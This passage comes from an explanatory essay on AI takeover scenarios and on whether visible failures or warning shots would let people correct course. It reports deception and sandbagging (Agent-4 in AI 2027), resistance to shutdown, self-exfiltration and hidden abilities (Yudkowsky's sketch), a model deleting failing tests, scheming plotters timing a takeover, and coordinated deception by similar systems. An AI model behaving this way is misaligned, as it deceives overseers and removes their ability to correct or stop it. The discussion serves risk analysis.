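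This ordering assumes that people deploy AI before it can foresee that an accident would get it shut down. The last column is also less certain than the others. In a follow-up article, Martin reversed the first two rows, ranking the pressure in the 2021 story below that in part I because people in the 2021 story put so much effort into repairs.

A 2021 survey by Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to judge how it had most likely come about. On average, they gave 18 percent to part I of *What failure looks like*, 16 percent to part II and 16 percent to a single system that suddenly becomes superintelligent. These three best-known scenarios made up about half of the risk, war and misuse another 26 percent, and other scenarios the rest. The researchers considered Christiano's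 two gradual stories together about twice as likely as the classic fast one.

### Accidents that don't stop anyone

Martin invented the story "Compounding Disasters" by assuming very strong competitive pressure, very bad decisions and very low patchability. In it, AI advisers mislead a government into terrible policies, and autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can destroy the weapons. These disasters are obvious, but each one leaves society less able to deal with the next. By the time AI takes over, society is too damaged to resist, so the AI doesn't need to be especially capable. Martin adds that the faults might even have been easy to fix if society had still been able to respond.

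The story casts doubt on the idea that an accident leaves people wiser and otherwise unharmed, since it can also destroy the trust and institutions they need to act on what they have learned. According to a comment on the original comparison, the damage from small disasters outweighs their value as warnings if, for example, AI has been spreading disinformation or a national surveillance system has collapsed.

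In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describes a scenario with accidents that people find easier to accept. It is his median scenario for a catastrophe, not for the future as a whole. Developers catch most of their systems' mistakes, but some get through and cause financial losses or deaths. The companies reply that self-driving cars have accidents too and that the benefits outweigh the harms. Hobbhahn thinks they would be right about those early systems, but the critics are worried about the more capable ones that come next.

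Scheming, in which an AI covertly works against the people overseeing it, also becomes routine in this scenario. People catch systems trying to switch off their own safeguards and deceive their users. The public dislikes this, but it doesn't lead to drastic action. Asked why they still use such systems, developers answer, "Yeah, they sometimes do that. But they are also really good at coding."

At least three companies are within six months of one another, and each copies the others' improvements within a few months, so none of them feels able to pause. Most citizens dislike AI, but they worry mainly about their jobs and don't form a powerful movement against it. Military and intelligence agencies know that a superintelligent system might escape control, but they are more afraid that another country will build one first. Getting from AI that transforms the economy to superintelligence takes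 six months to three years. In that time, the world could face a war, a man-made pandemic, a seizure of power by a company or country, or a loss of control to AI.

Partial success at alignment makes this situation more dangerous. Developers can control their systems well enough to make them extremely valuable, but have no reliable method for controlling superintelligence. If the early systems were useless or uncontrollable, developers would have much less reason to race. Hobbhahn finds his own scenario unsatisfying because he doesn't know which danger will come first, and so can't say which one people should work on.

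Ihor Kendiukhov thinks people could fail to act even without such intense pressure. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), he complains that most takeover stories feature a brilliant AI because they assume it must defeat a fairly competent humanity. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He wants more attention to AI that is only slightly better than people in the relevant fields and that a competent civilisation would catch.

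In his example, such an AI works with human sympathisers on a dangerous virus. The research is slow, and some of it appears on public blogs and forums. The people who worry about it have no power, while those with power are busy, believe the danger is exaggerated, or are helping. Elsewhere he imagines a minister telling a company to turn off its safety filters because they hurt industry, and developers abandoning an alignment method because it would raise costs by 2 percent. Unlike the companies in Critch's story, these systems may have goals that anyone can recognise as bad.

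Kendiukhov supports his view by citing embarrassing mistakes made by skilled organisations. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed the reward during one training run, so the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Mistakes like this show that skilled organisations can be careless, but they are weak evidence that one would ignore a publicly known plot to build a virus.

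Incompetence could also prevent a catastrophe. One commenter argued that AI research relies on many things working properly, and that a badly run world might suffer a disaster large enough to wreck its chip factories or laboratories but too small to kill everyone. In the commenter's example, AI fills the internet with scams and faulty code until hardly anyone can use it, and AI development mostly stops. Another commenter hoped that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations much more careful. Kendiukhov shared that hope and thought most futures in which humanity survives include such a near miss.

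### The comparison with climate change

Climate change is the best-known case of people continuing to do something profitable long after learning it is dangerous. Martin uses it to explain why people might take shortcuts with AI. He suggests that expecting otherwise may be like expecting the whole world to have stopped burning additional fossil fuels in the 1960s, as soon as there was plausible evidence of global warming. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, since governments have treated them with far more caution.

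According to Martin, the climate comparison is most relevant if the profits from AI arrive long before the damage, and if the damage falls mainly on people other than those who profit. The comparison fits the Production Web and gradual disempowerment well, because the benefits come at once while the harm is slow and spread across everyone. It fits less well when a factory invents its revenue, because the factory is cheating its own owner, who has strong reason to act quickly, though the owner only needs a repair that protects the owner's money. "Compounding Disasters" is the least like climate change, because a government whose own weapons are attacking its cities feels the effects right away.

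The comparison also depends on how well people understand the failures and how strongly the public reacts. Mass unemployment or growing inequality might turn the public against AI and lead governments to restrict it, which would slow down dangerous systems even if few voters had ever thought about misalignment.

### AI agents that notice a problem and leave it

In several of these stories, AI systems run the companies and do much of the checking. Researchers can test whether groups of AI systems act on problems they can see, though nobody can run an experiment on how governments would behave in these stories.

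In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one AI agent or to a team of a project manager and eight programmers. The main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents knew that a missed case would be fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so a program within budget could treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients, although 28 had sepsis. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget.

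The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they less often discovered that it was missing sick patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. These differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Some agents explained the problem away or left it to a colleague. Social scientists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, in which each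 member of a group leaves a problem to the others.

Giving the agents a group chat or having them review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of safety, with the power to change any part of the program. This brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the teams' shortfall was smaller (3 to 17 points), and diffusion of responsibility explained it less well.

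The agents in these tests all had the same goals and no competitors, so some of the inaction in the slow stories may not require competitive pressure. This makes it easier to believe that a society could neglect a visible danger. It is also somewhat encouraging, because putting someone in charge is much easier than ending an arms race. But the tests covered only small tasks and one family of models, and they are not direct evidence about people.

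Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied something closer to a world of rival interests, because each of their agents works for a different person. They compared teams of these agents with a single agent serving everybody, in 77 scenarios across four settings. In one setting, agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all of their users' jobs. Teams using Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the single agent. Agents also became more passive in larger groups. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents acted in teams of four, compared with 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

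Another setting was a fully booked clinic, where an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone else's routine appointment. In the harder version, the facts showing that a patient was urgent arrived over several calls. Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70 percent of patients, against 85 percent for the single agent. In 80 percent of the cases where a patient missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so lack of information was usually not the reason. In 57 percent, the agent handling the patient had all the facts when it last acted.

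These tests show that information can reach the right place without leading to action, although they measured how well groups performed, and the agents weren't ignoring warnings about AI. Here too, clear instructions solved most of the problem. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on facts from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call, success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent. The researchers could give every agent in the clinic the same instructions, but they caution that nobody can count on a leader or shared guidance where agents belonging to different people happen to meet. The rival companies and countries in the slow stories have no common manager either.

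## Fast-takeoff stories with little time to catch anything

In a fast takeoff, people never get the years that they waste in the slow stories, so even a careful society might lose control.

### One system pulls ahead

In the classic version, popularized by Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, or far better than people at nearly everything, and takes control of a world that otherwise looks much like today's. In a published exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky sketched how this might happen. A company uses an AI to help with a dozen internal experiments. The next version is better at designing AI, so the company sets it to work on itself. Excited by the result, the staff argue about whether to alert anyone outside the company and decide not to. Meanwhile, they give the AI ten times the computing power. The resulting AI works out that people exist and that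 it should hide its abilities from them. It copies itself elsewhere on the internet, and the copy runs experiments on stolen processors until it is superintelligent.

Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one of many possible routes. The staff in his sketch have one good opportunity to stop, when they are deciding whether to add computing power. At that point nothing has gone wrong, and their latest results are their best yet.

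### The Flash Economy

A fast takeoff can happen without a single winner. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch also tells a much faster version of the Production Web, which he calls a "flash economy". A fictional company, CoinMart, invents a digital currency and, to encourage its use, gives away software that can negotiate business deals by email. Developers use the software to build "decentralized autonomous organizations" (DAOs), which in this story are AIs that find profitable deals, arrange them and keep a share of the profit. Each DAO roughly aims to maximise production and exchange in its industry.

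| Time | What the DAOs are doing | Who might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | Dozens of them are arranging deals | Nobody has a reason to |
| Day 90 | Many can predict how companies and markets will behave, and some do their own AI research | Nobody yet sees a threat |
| Day 150 | They have deals with almost every major company, helped by anonymous news sites that they secretly run | Well-connected executives and surveillance agencies have noticed, but most people haven't |
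| Month 6 | They have begun building mines and well-defended factories | Governments haven't agreed on a response |
| Month 12 | They are building 100,000 free houses a day | Some regulators are worried, but the public is delighted |
| Year 2 | They get rid of the world's nuclear weapons, sending armed drones to persuade some of the leaders | Nobody can |

Three DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week if none ran out of materials. The story ends as the Production Web does, with machines using up what people need to live.

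The people who notice early have about three months, from the first leaks on news sites around day 90 to the start of construction, to organise action against free software that anyone can download and that seems to be making everybody richer. Martin, who with Clarke compared this story with the slower ones, thought the DAOs' faults might be fairly easy to correct. But nobody in the story has time to organise the corrections, and the DAOs hand out cars and yachts to discourage regulation.

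Critch's "flash war" leaves no time to intervene. Two countries each set up a system to detect an attack and respond with total destruction, and one system malfunctions. Putting people in charge of the response doesn't help if they have orders to retaliate and the system gives them false information. Critch notes that a slower war would give peacemakers more chances to step in.

### Taking power from a weak position

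In a fast-takeoff story, a single decision to build the system and let it run may be enough to cause disaster. If the developers keep it contained, it might persuade them to release it or escape on its own.

In Christiano's 2021 story, AI already runs the factories and drones when it turns on people. The system in Yudkowsky's sketch has only some stolen processors, and the difficult part is getting from there to controlling the world. It needs a method that works against everyone else, such as extraordinary skill at manipulation, a deadly technology or the ability to break into almost any computer.

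Martin thinks there may be hard limits to some of these, including persuasion. He also points out that the difficulty of the task depends partly on how vulnerable society is, and that society already has serious weaknesses, such as exposure to engineered viruses. The DAOs have an easier task than the lone system because they can spend a year earning money and buying what they need. Skeptics will therefore mostly question whether AI could become so capable so quickly in the fast stories, and whether people would be so careless for so long in the slow ones.

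### Would a weaker system have come first?

Christiano's main objection, which he put to Yudkowsky, is that if a system could improve itself to the point of ending the world in a day, then years earlier another system could have done it in a month, and would have done it first. He expects AI to double the speed of AI research at some point, then perhaps to double it again after six months, and again after another three. On this view, AI overtakes human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, before it can double its abilities in ten seconds.

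Yudkowsky agreed that earlier systems would exist, but did not agree that they would have a noticeable fraction of the later systems' effect. He said chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology of humans, but they haven't built spaceships that get 10 percent of the way to the Moon. He also said that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin used 95 percent of its ideas and handled 10 percent as many transactions.

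Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows or dies out depending on how many neutrons each generation produces for every neutron in the one before. If the number is 0.999, almost no neutrons are left after 10,000 generations, and if it is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. An engineer who saw only the two designs might think them almost identical. Yudkowsky suggested that AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in only a month, or even an hour.

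Some earlier systems might also be impressive without anyone outside the laboratory seeing much change. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes far longer. Yudkowsky imagined a company that had the technology to make cars drive themselves, but the world ended a few years before the cars would have gone on sale.

He thought people might misread the early signs too. An AI that partly understood its situation would start avoiding some things its operators object to, and the operators would probably be pleased with how well it was behaving. If they did recognise the danger and stop, he expected that they would fail to align the system and that somebody else would go ahead.

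Christiano answered that chimpanzees are a poor guide because evolution didn't select them for usefulness, whereas developers try to make AI as useful as they can at every stage. Yudkowsky replied that humans show that a fairly small change to a brain can produce a mind with far wider abilities, regardless of what evolution selected for. He also cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which broke the trend in its field. Christiano thought such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, and are much less likely in an industry that has already invested trillions of dollars.

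Yudkowsky's examples show that a small technical difference can have an enormous effect, but not that AI will work this way. The chain reaction is the most persuasive of them if AI can improve itself without waiting for anything else, but it is less persuasive if each improvement also requires new chips or long experiments. Christiano accepted that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day started to. He also said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

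Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find something to bet on. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe. But Yudkowsky would win that bet only if the catastrophe came first, and then he couldn't collect.

### Lessons from AI that people can still stop

Even if Christiano is right and people get years of experience with weaker systems, that experience may not be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can learn only from AI they can still stop, and that the lessons need not carry over to AI they can't. An alignment method has to work the first time it is used on AI that people can't stop, because nobody will be able to correct a failure.

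Yudkowsky has illustrated this with a city that raises a dragon. People can learn a great deal while the dragon is small, but some day the dragon will be able to defeat the army and burn the city down. What they learned from the small dragon then has to hold for the large one. This is true whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, so the argument challenges people who expect a slow takeoff just as much.

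He also gave a rough example in which two dozen things change between AI whose failures people can safely observe and AI whose failure would kill them. Careful researchers might see early signs of twelve of the changes and imagine another six in advance, but the remaining six would still surprise them.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, make a similar point about testing. They write that you can't find out whether somebody would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while you watch.

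Buck Shlegeris, who works on keeping control of AI systems that might be misaligned, objected that a difference between two situations doesn't by itself show that a method will fail in the second. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky would have to explain why an AI's being able to take over would break a method that had worked until then. If the AI is already plotting, the reason is clear, since it has been waiting for its chance. But if it isn't plotting, Shlegeris saw no reason why the methods that kept it from plotting should stop working just when it became able to take over.

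Yudkowsky replied that many other things would change too. The AI would be smarter than any person, an earlier AI would have written it, and it would have options that no system had during training. He added that existing methods were already failing, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was deleting tests that its code didn't pass instead of fixing the code.

Christiano takes a position between these two. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that could be fatal, but thinks they can learn useful things from experiments and failures beforehand. This seems the most reasonable reading of the argument. The dragon shows that a good record with weak systems isn't proof, but it can still be valuable evidence, especially if each system differs only a little from the one before. One critic of the institute's view estimated that three years with AI of roughly human ability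 would make a takeover about three times less likely.

### Soares on whether a warning would help

Early arguments about AI risk often assumed that no meaningful warning would come. According to *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, that assumption looks weaker now because AI has turned out to be very good at some things and poor at others, and because takeoff may be slow. In the October 2022 essay *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares doubted that a warning would make much difference anyway.

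Soares's evidence was the response to COVID-19. In early 2021 he had advised people to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. One obvious goal was a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. A ban should have been fairly easy to win, since the pandemic had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, governments often fund the laboratories themselves, and the experiments make little money. Yet campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing", and the US government was still funding such research. Soares concluded that governments were even less likely to restrain AI, because it makes companies rich and its dangers are harder to explain.

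He saw some merit in the hope that sympathetic advisers would be more senior by the next crisis, but he thought anyone relying on it should explain why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than they had been in 2021.

In the main reply to Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a government can fail at one task and still succeed at a harder one. He said COVID-19 was only one example, so it left perhaps a 10 percent chance of a sensible response to AI. Other commenters suggested nuclear weapons as a harder case, because they have spread very slowly even though many countries had far stronger reasons to want them than anyone has to want gain-of-function research. Another commenter pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and had the power to pressure smaller countries. Someone else recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg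 that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them.

These replies show that Soares concluded too much from one failure. They do less to answer his point about money, because a great many people want AI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, added that the argument had always been that AI would require governments to do better than any government ever has, not that governments always fail.

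Shah and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thought Soares was considering the wrong audience. They had always hoped a warning would influence AI companies, which could put more work into alignment without waiting for a new law.

Two readers gave very different rough estimates of how likely a warning shot was and whether it would help. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10 percent. If one came, he gave an 80 percent chance that people would respond by becoming more cautious and doing more alignment research, and a 70 percent chance that this would be enough. Eli Lifland considered only futures that would otherwise end in catastrophe, and put the chance of a warning shot at 75 percent. He then gave a 50 percent chance that people concerned about AI risk would have a good plan ready, a 35 percent chance that they would have the influence to carry it out, and a 5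 percent chance that it would then prevent the catastrophe. Once a warning has come, Larsen's figures imply a 56 percent chance of success and Lifland's less than 1 percent.

### A slow takeoff with one project far ahead

Other stories fall between fast and slow. People usually picture a slow takeoff as many companies advancing side by side. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, expected a slow takeoff to give competitors time to catch up, and thought that a world with several advanced AI systems would be less exposed to a treacherous turn by any one of them. But in 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even if AI changed the world fairly gradually, one project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take over the world.

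He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, Germany in 1939 could probably have defeated every country of 1910 combined. A 30-year lead shrinks to 3 years if events move 10 times faster, and to less than 4 months if they move 100 times faster.

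A project could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret. Suppose the leader makes 12 secret discoveries a year and each of nine rivals makes 10. Together the rivals make 90, but none can use the others' secrets, so the leader's advantage over each rival grows by two discoveries a year. All ten projects can use published discoveries, so publication doesn't help the rivals catch up.

Kokotajlo thought a project could keep its secrets for long enough. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, but still took four more years to build its own bomb. An AI project might also survive for years without selling anything, as DeepMind had done while losing about a billion dollars a year. He saw at least a 30 percent chance that some project would gain a decisive advantage in such a world.

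In his example, the leading companies stop publishing and one of them has a one-year lead, which leaks and spying later cut to six months. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but his own assumptions give only 5 to 50 years. The six-month lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if events moved at least 60 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution.

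Christiano objected that a project which kept everything to itself would fall behind. It would need computers, energy and other people's secret discoveries, and it could get them only by trading. Kokotajlo accepted that in a fast-growing economy a project with nothing to sell would soon be poor compared with its rivals. He suggested that a government could tax the whole AI industry to pay for a secret project, while another commenter suggested selling the use of an AI without revealing how it works. Kokotajlo later said that the essay's central argument had been mistaken. He still thought one project could gain a decisive lead in a slow takeoff, but he now saw a strong tendency against it when progress is spread across many projects.

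If it did happen, the public could spend years watching AI products fail and get fixed, yet learn little about the system that mattered. Only the leading project's staff could see that system misbehave, so everyone else's chance to respond would depend on one of them speaking out.

### Caught in September, decided by November

This is roughly what happens in *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and others. They tried to predict accurately, though within a few months they had added about a year and a half to their forecast for when AI would outperform the best human programmers. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to help build the next.

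In April 2027 the company's staff are trying to align Agent-3. The system flatters users and covers up its failures, and early in training it sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer with more training, but the staff can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or just better at lying. They patch the problems they find without knowing whether they have reached the cause. They also test their methods on models they have deliberately misaligned, and the methods fail on the worst ones. Agent-3 isn't plotting against the company, but people need several days to check what it does in one. Without specific evidence against it, most of the staff decide that it is probably fine.

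By June, AI is producing about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month, but overall progress is only about five times faster than normal because computing power is growing no faster than before. In August the President asks whether the systems are really on America's side, and OpenBrain assures him that they are. Officials and the company agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres in case anything suspicious happens.

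In September of the scenario, OpenBrain is running Agent-4, and the company's tests pick up signs that the system is deceiving people and deliberately underperforming. In October someone leaks this to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind.

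AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, which then builds a successor that is loyal to it instead of to people. AI builds huge numbers of robots as quickly as the United States built bombers in the Second World War, and when it has enough, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and brings in outside researchers. It switches to AI designs whose reasoning people can read, so that researchers can catch misalignment as it appears, and the superintelligence it eventually builds obeys the committee.

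People in this scenario get about five months of ambiguous signs, then one clear warning with a month or two to act on it. Two members changing their votes would have reversed the decision to continue. Research also continues while they deliberate. By August, AI is making OpenBrain's research 25 times faster, so two months of discussion is long enough for algorithmic progress that would otherwise take more than four years.

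The safer ending also depends on Agent-4 letting people shut it down. When a reader questioned this, one author agreed it was a good objection and suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at company politics, or that the committee might make its decision where Agent-4 couldn't see. In the AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Agent-4 resists. OpenBrain also has two American rivals only a month behind it, so both could overtake it if it stopped work for two months to debate the evidence.

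## The case that years of visible failures let people correct course

Rohin Shah expects a slow takeoff, which would give people much longer to respond than the committee has in *AI 2027*. People could then correct AI systems while using them, and the systems would probably fail in smaller ways before any of them could cause extinction. Shah's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarises four conversations with people who share some of this optimism. They thought sudden jumps in capability were fairly unlikely and expected the problem to be easier to solve once people knew more about powerful AI. They also expected machine-learning researchers to try to fix the problem as evidence of it grew.

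This optimism depends on the speed of takeoff. Shah finds it hard to picture a coherent fast takeoff, but when he tries to predict its outcome, he gets something like an 80 percent chance of doom.

### The cash register that gave away food

Daniel Kokotajlo asked for a concrete example of the warnings Shah had in mind. He kept imagining AI that was either clever enough to hide its treachery until it was too late or too stupid to be treacherous. Shah answered with a story about a company that adapts a language model to take orders and payment in restaurants. Soon after launch, a customer discovers that mentioning a recent breakup gets them a free meal.

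The company isn't worried at first, because the system usually adapts when people take advantage of it. Two days later customers can still trick it out of meals, which is costing millions of dollars, so the company takes the system down and puts people back on the tills. Its engineers need a few months to find the cause. During training the system couldn't change the price of a meal but could influence the tip, and it learned to value tips 100 times as much as other money. Customers who trick it out of a meal often feel guilty and leave a large tip, so it had no reason to stop them. Safety researchers recognise this as a capable system pursuing the wrong goal, and word spreads at least among their colleagues at the leading AI companies.

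Nobody dies in this story, but executives who ignored a theoretical argument might listen after losing millions. Kokotajlo thought this was a coherent possibility, but he wondered whether such losses would deter companies in a race, and whether the engineers would settle for a quick fix or decide that the system just needed to be smarter. Shah expected some people to object that we can't learn anything about superintelligence from a faulty till. He would answer that the failure they feared was unlikely, or that it would show up in weaker systems, at least in a milder form that researchers could learn from.

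### Clumsy deception before skilled deception

The till does not try to hide what it is doing. Deception is a harder case, because a system that deceives people well leaves no evidence. But Shah thinks AI will get better at deception gradually, as it does at other things. Everyone knows that people deceive each other because some of them get caught, and he expects the same of AI by default, since systems that lie badly would appear before any that lie well.

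Evan Hubinger disagreed in a 2020 essay. He expected the AI systems in a takeoff to be very similar to one another. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so its developer can afford to run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to license one than to train their own. Rivals who train their own will stick to a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt is expensive. Companies will also use each generation of AI to help build the next.

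Hubinger concluded that the systems in use would probably all be aligned or all be misaligned, even in a slow takeoff with many companies. If the first advanced system is deceptive and its developers miss this during training, the near-identical systems that follow can wait to turn on people together until people can no longer recover. There would then be no early, clumsy attempt by one system to expose the others.

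In the comments, Shah replied that systems built with the same algorithms could still differ in alignment, because companies train them further on different data for different jobs. He listed five ways people might get a warning of deception, and thought only the last was clearly less likely if systems were similar.

| How the warning comes about | Hubinger's view |
|---|---|
| An AI too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad, which makes it clear that more capable systems built the same way would deceive people | Not really a warning shot, because the AI isn't deceptive |
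| A misaligned AI tries to deceive people and fails | Less likely if the systems are similar, because a joint attempt is harder to bungle |
| A misaligned AI whose developers are about to replace it takes a desperate chance | Less likely, because its replacement probably has similar goals |
| A person shows convincingly that an AI is misaligned | Just as likely, but not a warning shot if the AI has done no harm |
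| Another AI shows this | Unlikely, because aligned and misaligned systems wouldn't exist at the same time |

They disagreed largely about what counts as a warning shot. Hubinger assumed that developers would notice an AI that deceived clumsily during training and not release it, and he counted only systems that cause obvious harm in the real world. He said that studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory is different from having Chernobyl as an example. Shah counted anything that could bring experts to agree, including a failure in training, because he thought politicians would listen to experts who agreed and could explain the danger simply. One of his examples was an AI-controlled boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. He thought the lesson was obvious, but the example had been surprisingly influential.

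Kokotajlo, who joined the discussion, had been thinking of accidents that killed someone or cost millions of dollars. He expected plenty of evidence of danger and thought the difficulty was getting people to take it seriously. He moved toward Shah's definition, mostly because Shah talked to more AI experts than he did.

Shah also asked why misaligned systems should share goals. Hubinger answered that copies obviously would, that a deceptive system could pass its goals on to a successor it helped build, and that similar training would tend to produce similar proxy goals. This is convincing for copies of a single model but less so for systems from rival companies, which might have different goals and something to gain by exposing one another.

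Kokotajlo defended Hubinger's conclusion by comparing AI to sailors planning a mutiny. Sensible sailors keep quiet until enough of them are ready, so the captain may get no warning even though their strength grows gradually. AI might likewise become good at deceiving people and judging its own chances before it became good at taking over, in which case its first attempt would succeed. Shah agreed that people might never see a failed takeover, but he didn't think this mattered much because he expected AI to have lied about many smaller things by then.

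He gave rough probabilities for warnings of different sizes, assuming steady progress and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI capable of each kind of harm is doing a significant share of the world's work. He gave 95 percent to minor deceptions that mostly damage trust, such as a cleaning robot sweeping dust under the rug although it knows its owner would object. He gave 90 percent to conduct comparable to a crime, such as an AI embezzling from the company it runs. He gave 60 percent to something that would be huge news, such as an AI blowing up an enemy's building after hiding the plan from its own users, and 20 percent to a failed attempt to take over the world. The warnings he considered most likely are also the easiest to ignore. Kokotajlo agreed that people would probably get weak warnings but thought these would make them only a little more careful.

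### Why the first attack might come too early

The pseudonymous writer titotal argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that overconfident AI would ruin the plans of more capable AI by attacking too soon. To illustrate, titotal simulated a thousand AI systems that are all secretly plotting to take over. Each estimates how many years it must gather resources to have a good chance of winning, say 80 percent. The right answer is ten years, and the estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve.

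Most of these systems would be reasonably well prepared by the time they attacked, but the system with the lowest estimate attacks first. Over many simulation runs, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years and never came close to ten.

More plotters make an early attack more likely, because each is as likely to guess too low as too high. Every additional plotter halves the chance that nobody attacks early, so that chance is 1 in 8 with three plotters and about 1 in 1,000 with ten. In titotal's simulation with ten plotters, the first attack most often came after about 7.5 years.

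In a second version, companies release the systems one after another over five years. Better systems need less preparation, so the time required falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of the estimates falls from three years to one. In 10,000 runs, the first attack came after a median of 1.7 years and was a median of 7.6 years premature.

The plotters won in one version, where releases were spread over 50 years and the first systems needed 100 years of preparation while the last needed only one. Even the most overconfident early systems were still preparing when faster and more accurate ones arrived. When titotal cut the initial preparation time from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again.

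These numbers are only illustrative, as titotal stresses. The argument also depends on the plotters making different mistakes. A thousand copies of one model would probably make much the same estimate, so if Hubinger is right about how similar the systems will be, a thousand plotters might behave more like three independent ones. Cautious plotters could also wait until they were almost certain to win, but titotal points out that waiting is risky too, because people might discover the plot or a newer AI might act first. The weakest systems would have the most reason to hurry.

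A failed attack would also have to frighten people enough to make them act. As evidence that it could, titotal cites the September 11 attacks, which killed about 3,000 people and led to 20 years of stricter airport security, and Chernobyl, which held back nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll. The system that makes the worst estimate may well be bad at fighting too, so the first attack might be laughable and leave people feeling safer. In titotal's view, a series of ever stronger attacks would correct that impression.

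Well-meaning AI could scare people too, for example by mistaking paintball players for soldiers and bombing them. The public might demand restrictions whether the AI was misaligned or incompetent, but researchers would learn little from such an accident about how to align AI.

### What three years might change

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published an introduction to its view that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. The institute wrote that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. A reader objected that this hadn't been true of chess, Go, essay writing or programming. One defender accepted that the passage exaggerated, but asked whether three years to work with near-human AI would change the conclusion.

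A critic replied that if AI about as good as people at programming, research and computer security exists for several years before superintelligence, people will have its help when they build superintelligence. The same critic thought three such years would make a takeover about three times less likely, cutting a 60 percent risk, for example, to 20 percent.

The critic also thought that leaving those years out made the institute's argument hard to assess. It was like warning that America would be invaded on the east coast when it might just as well be invaded on the west. The advice to build a larger army might be the same either way, but the forecast would be misleading.

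Defenders of the document had several answers. One thought that nobody could predict the window well enough to plan around it, and that people hoping to make the most of it were relying on an assortment of long shots. This defender preferred to work toward a pause in AI development. Another reply was that near-human AI might not speed up safety research as much as it sped up work on more powerful AI, and might not reduce the amount of safety research needed. Yudkowsky doubted that even two-thirds of the solutions developed on weaker AI would work on AI that could kill everyone, and said that two-thirds wouldn't be enough anyway.

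The threefold reduction is one critic's judgement, with no published calculation to support it. It is more plausible if people spend the years of visible failures using AI for safety research than if they spend them racing to build the next system.

### Whether institutions respond to danger

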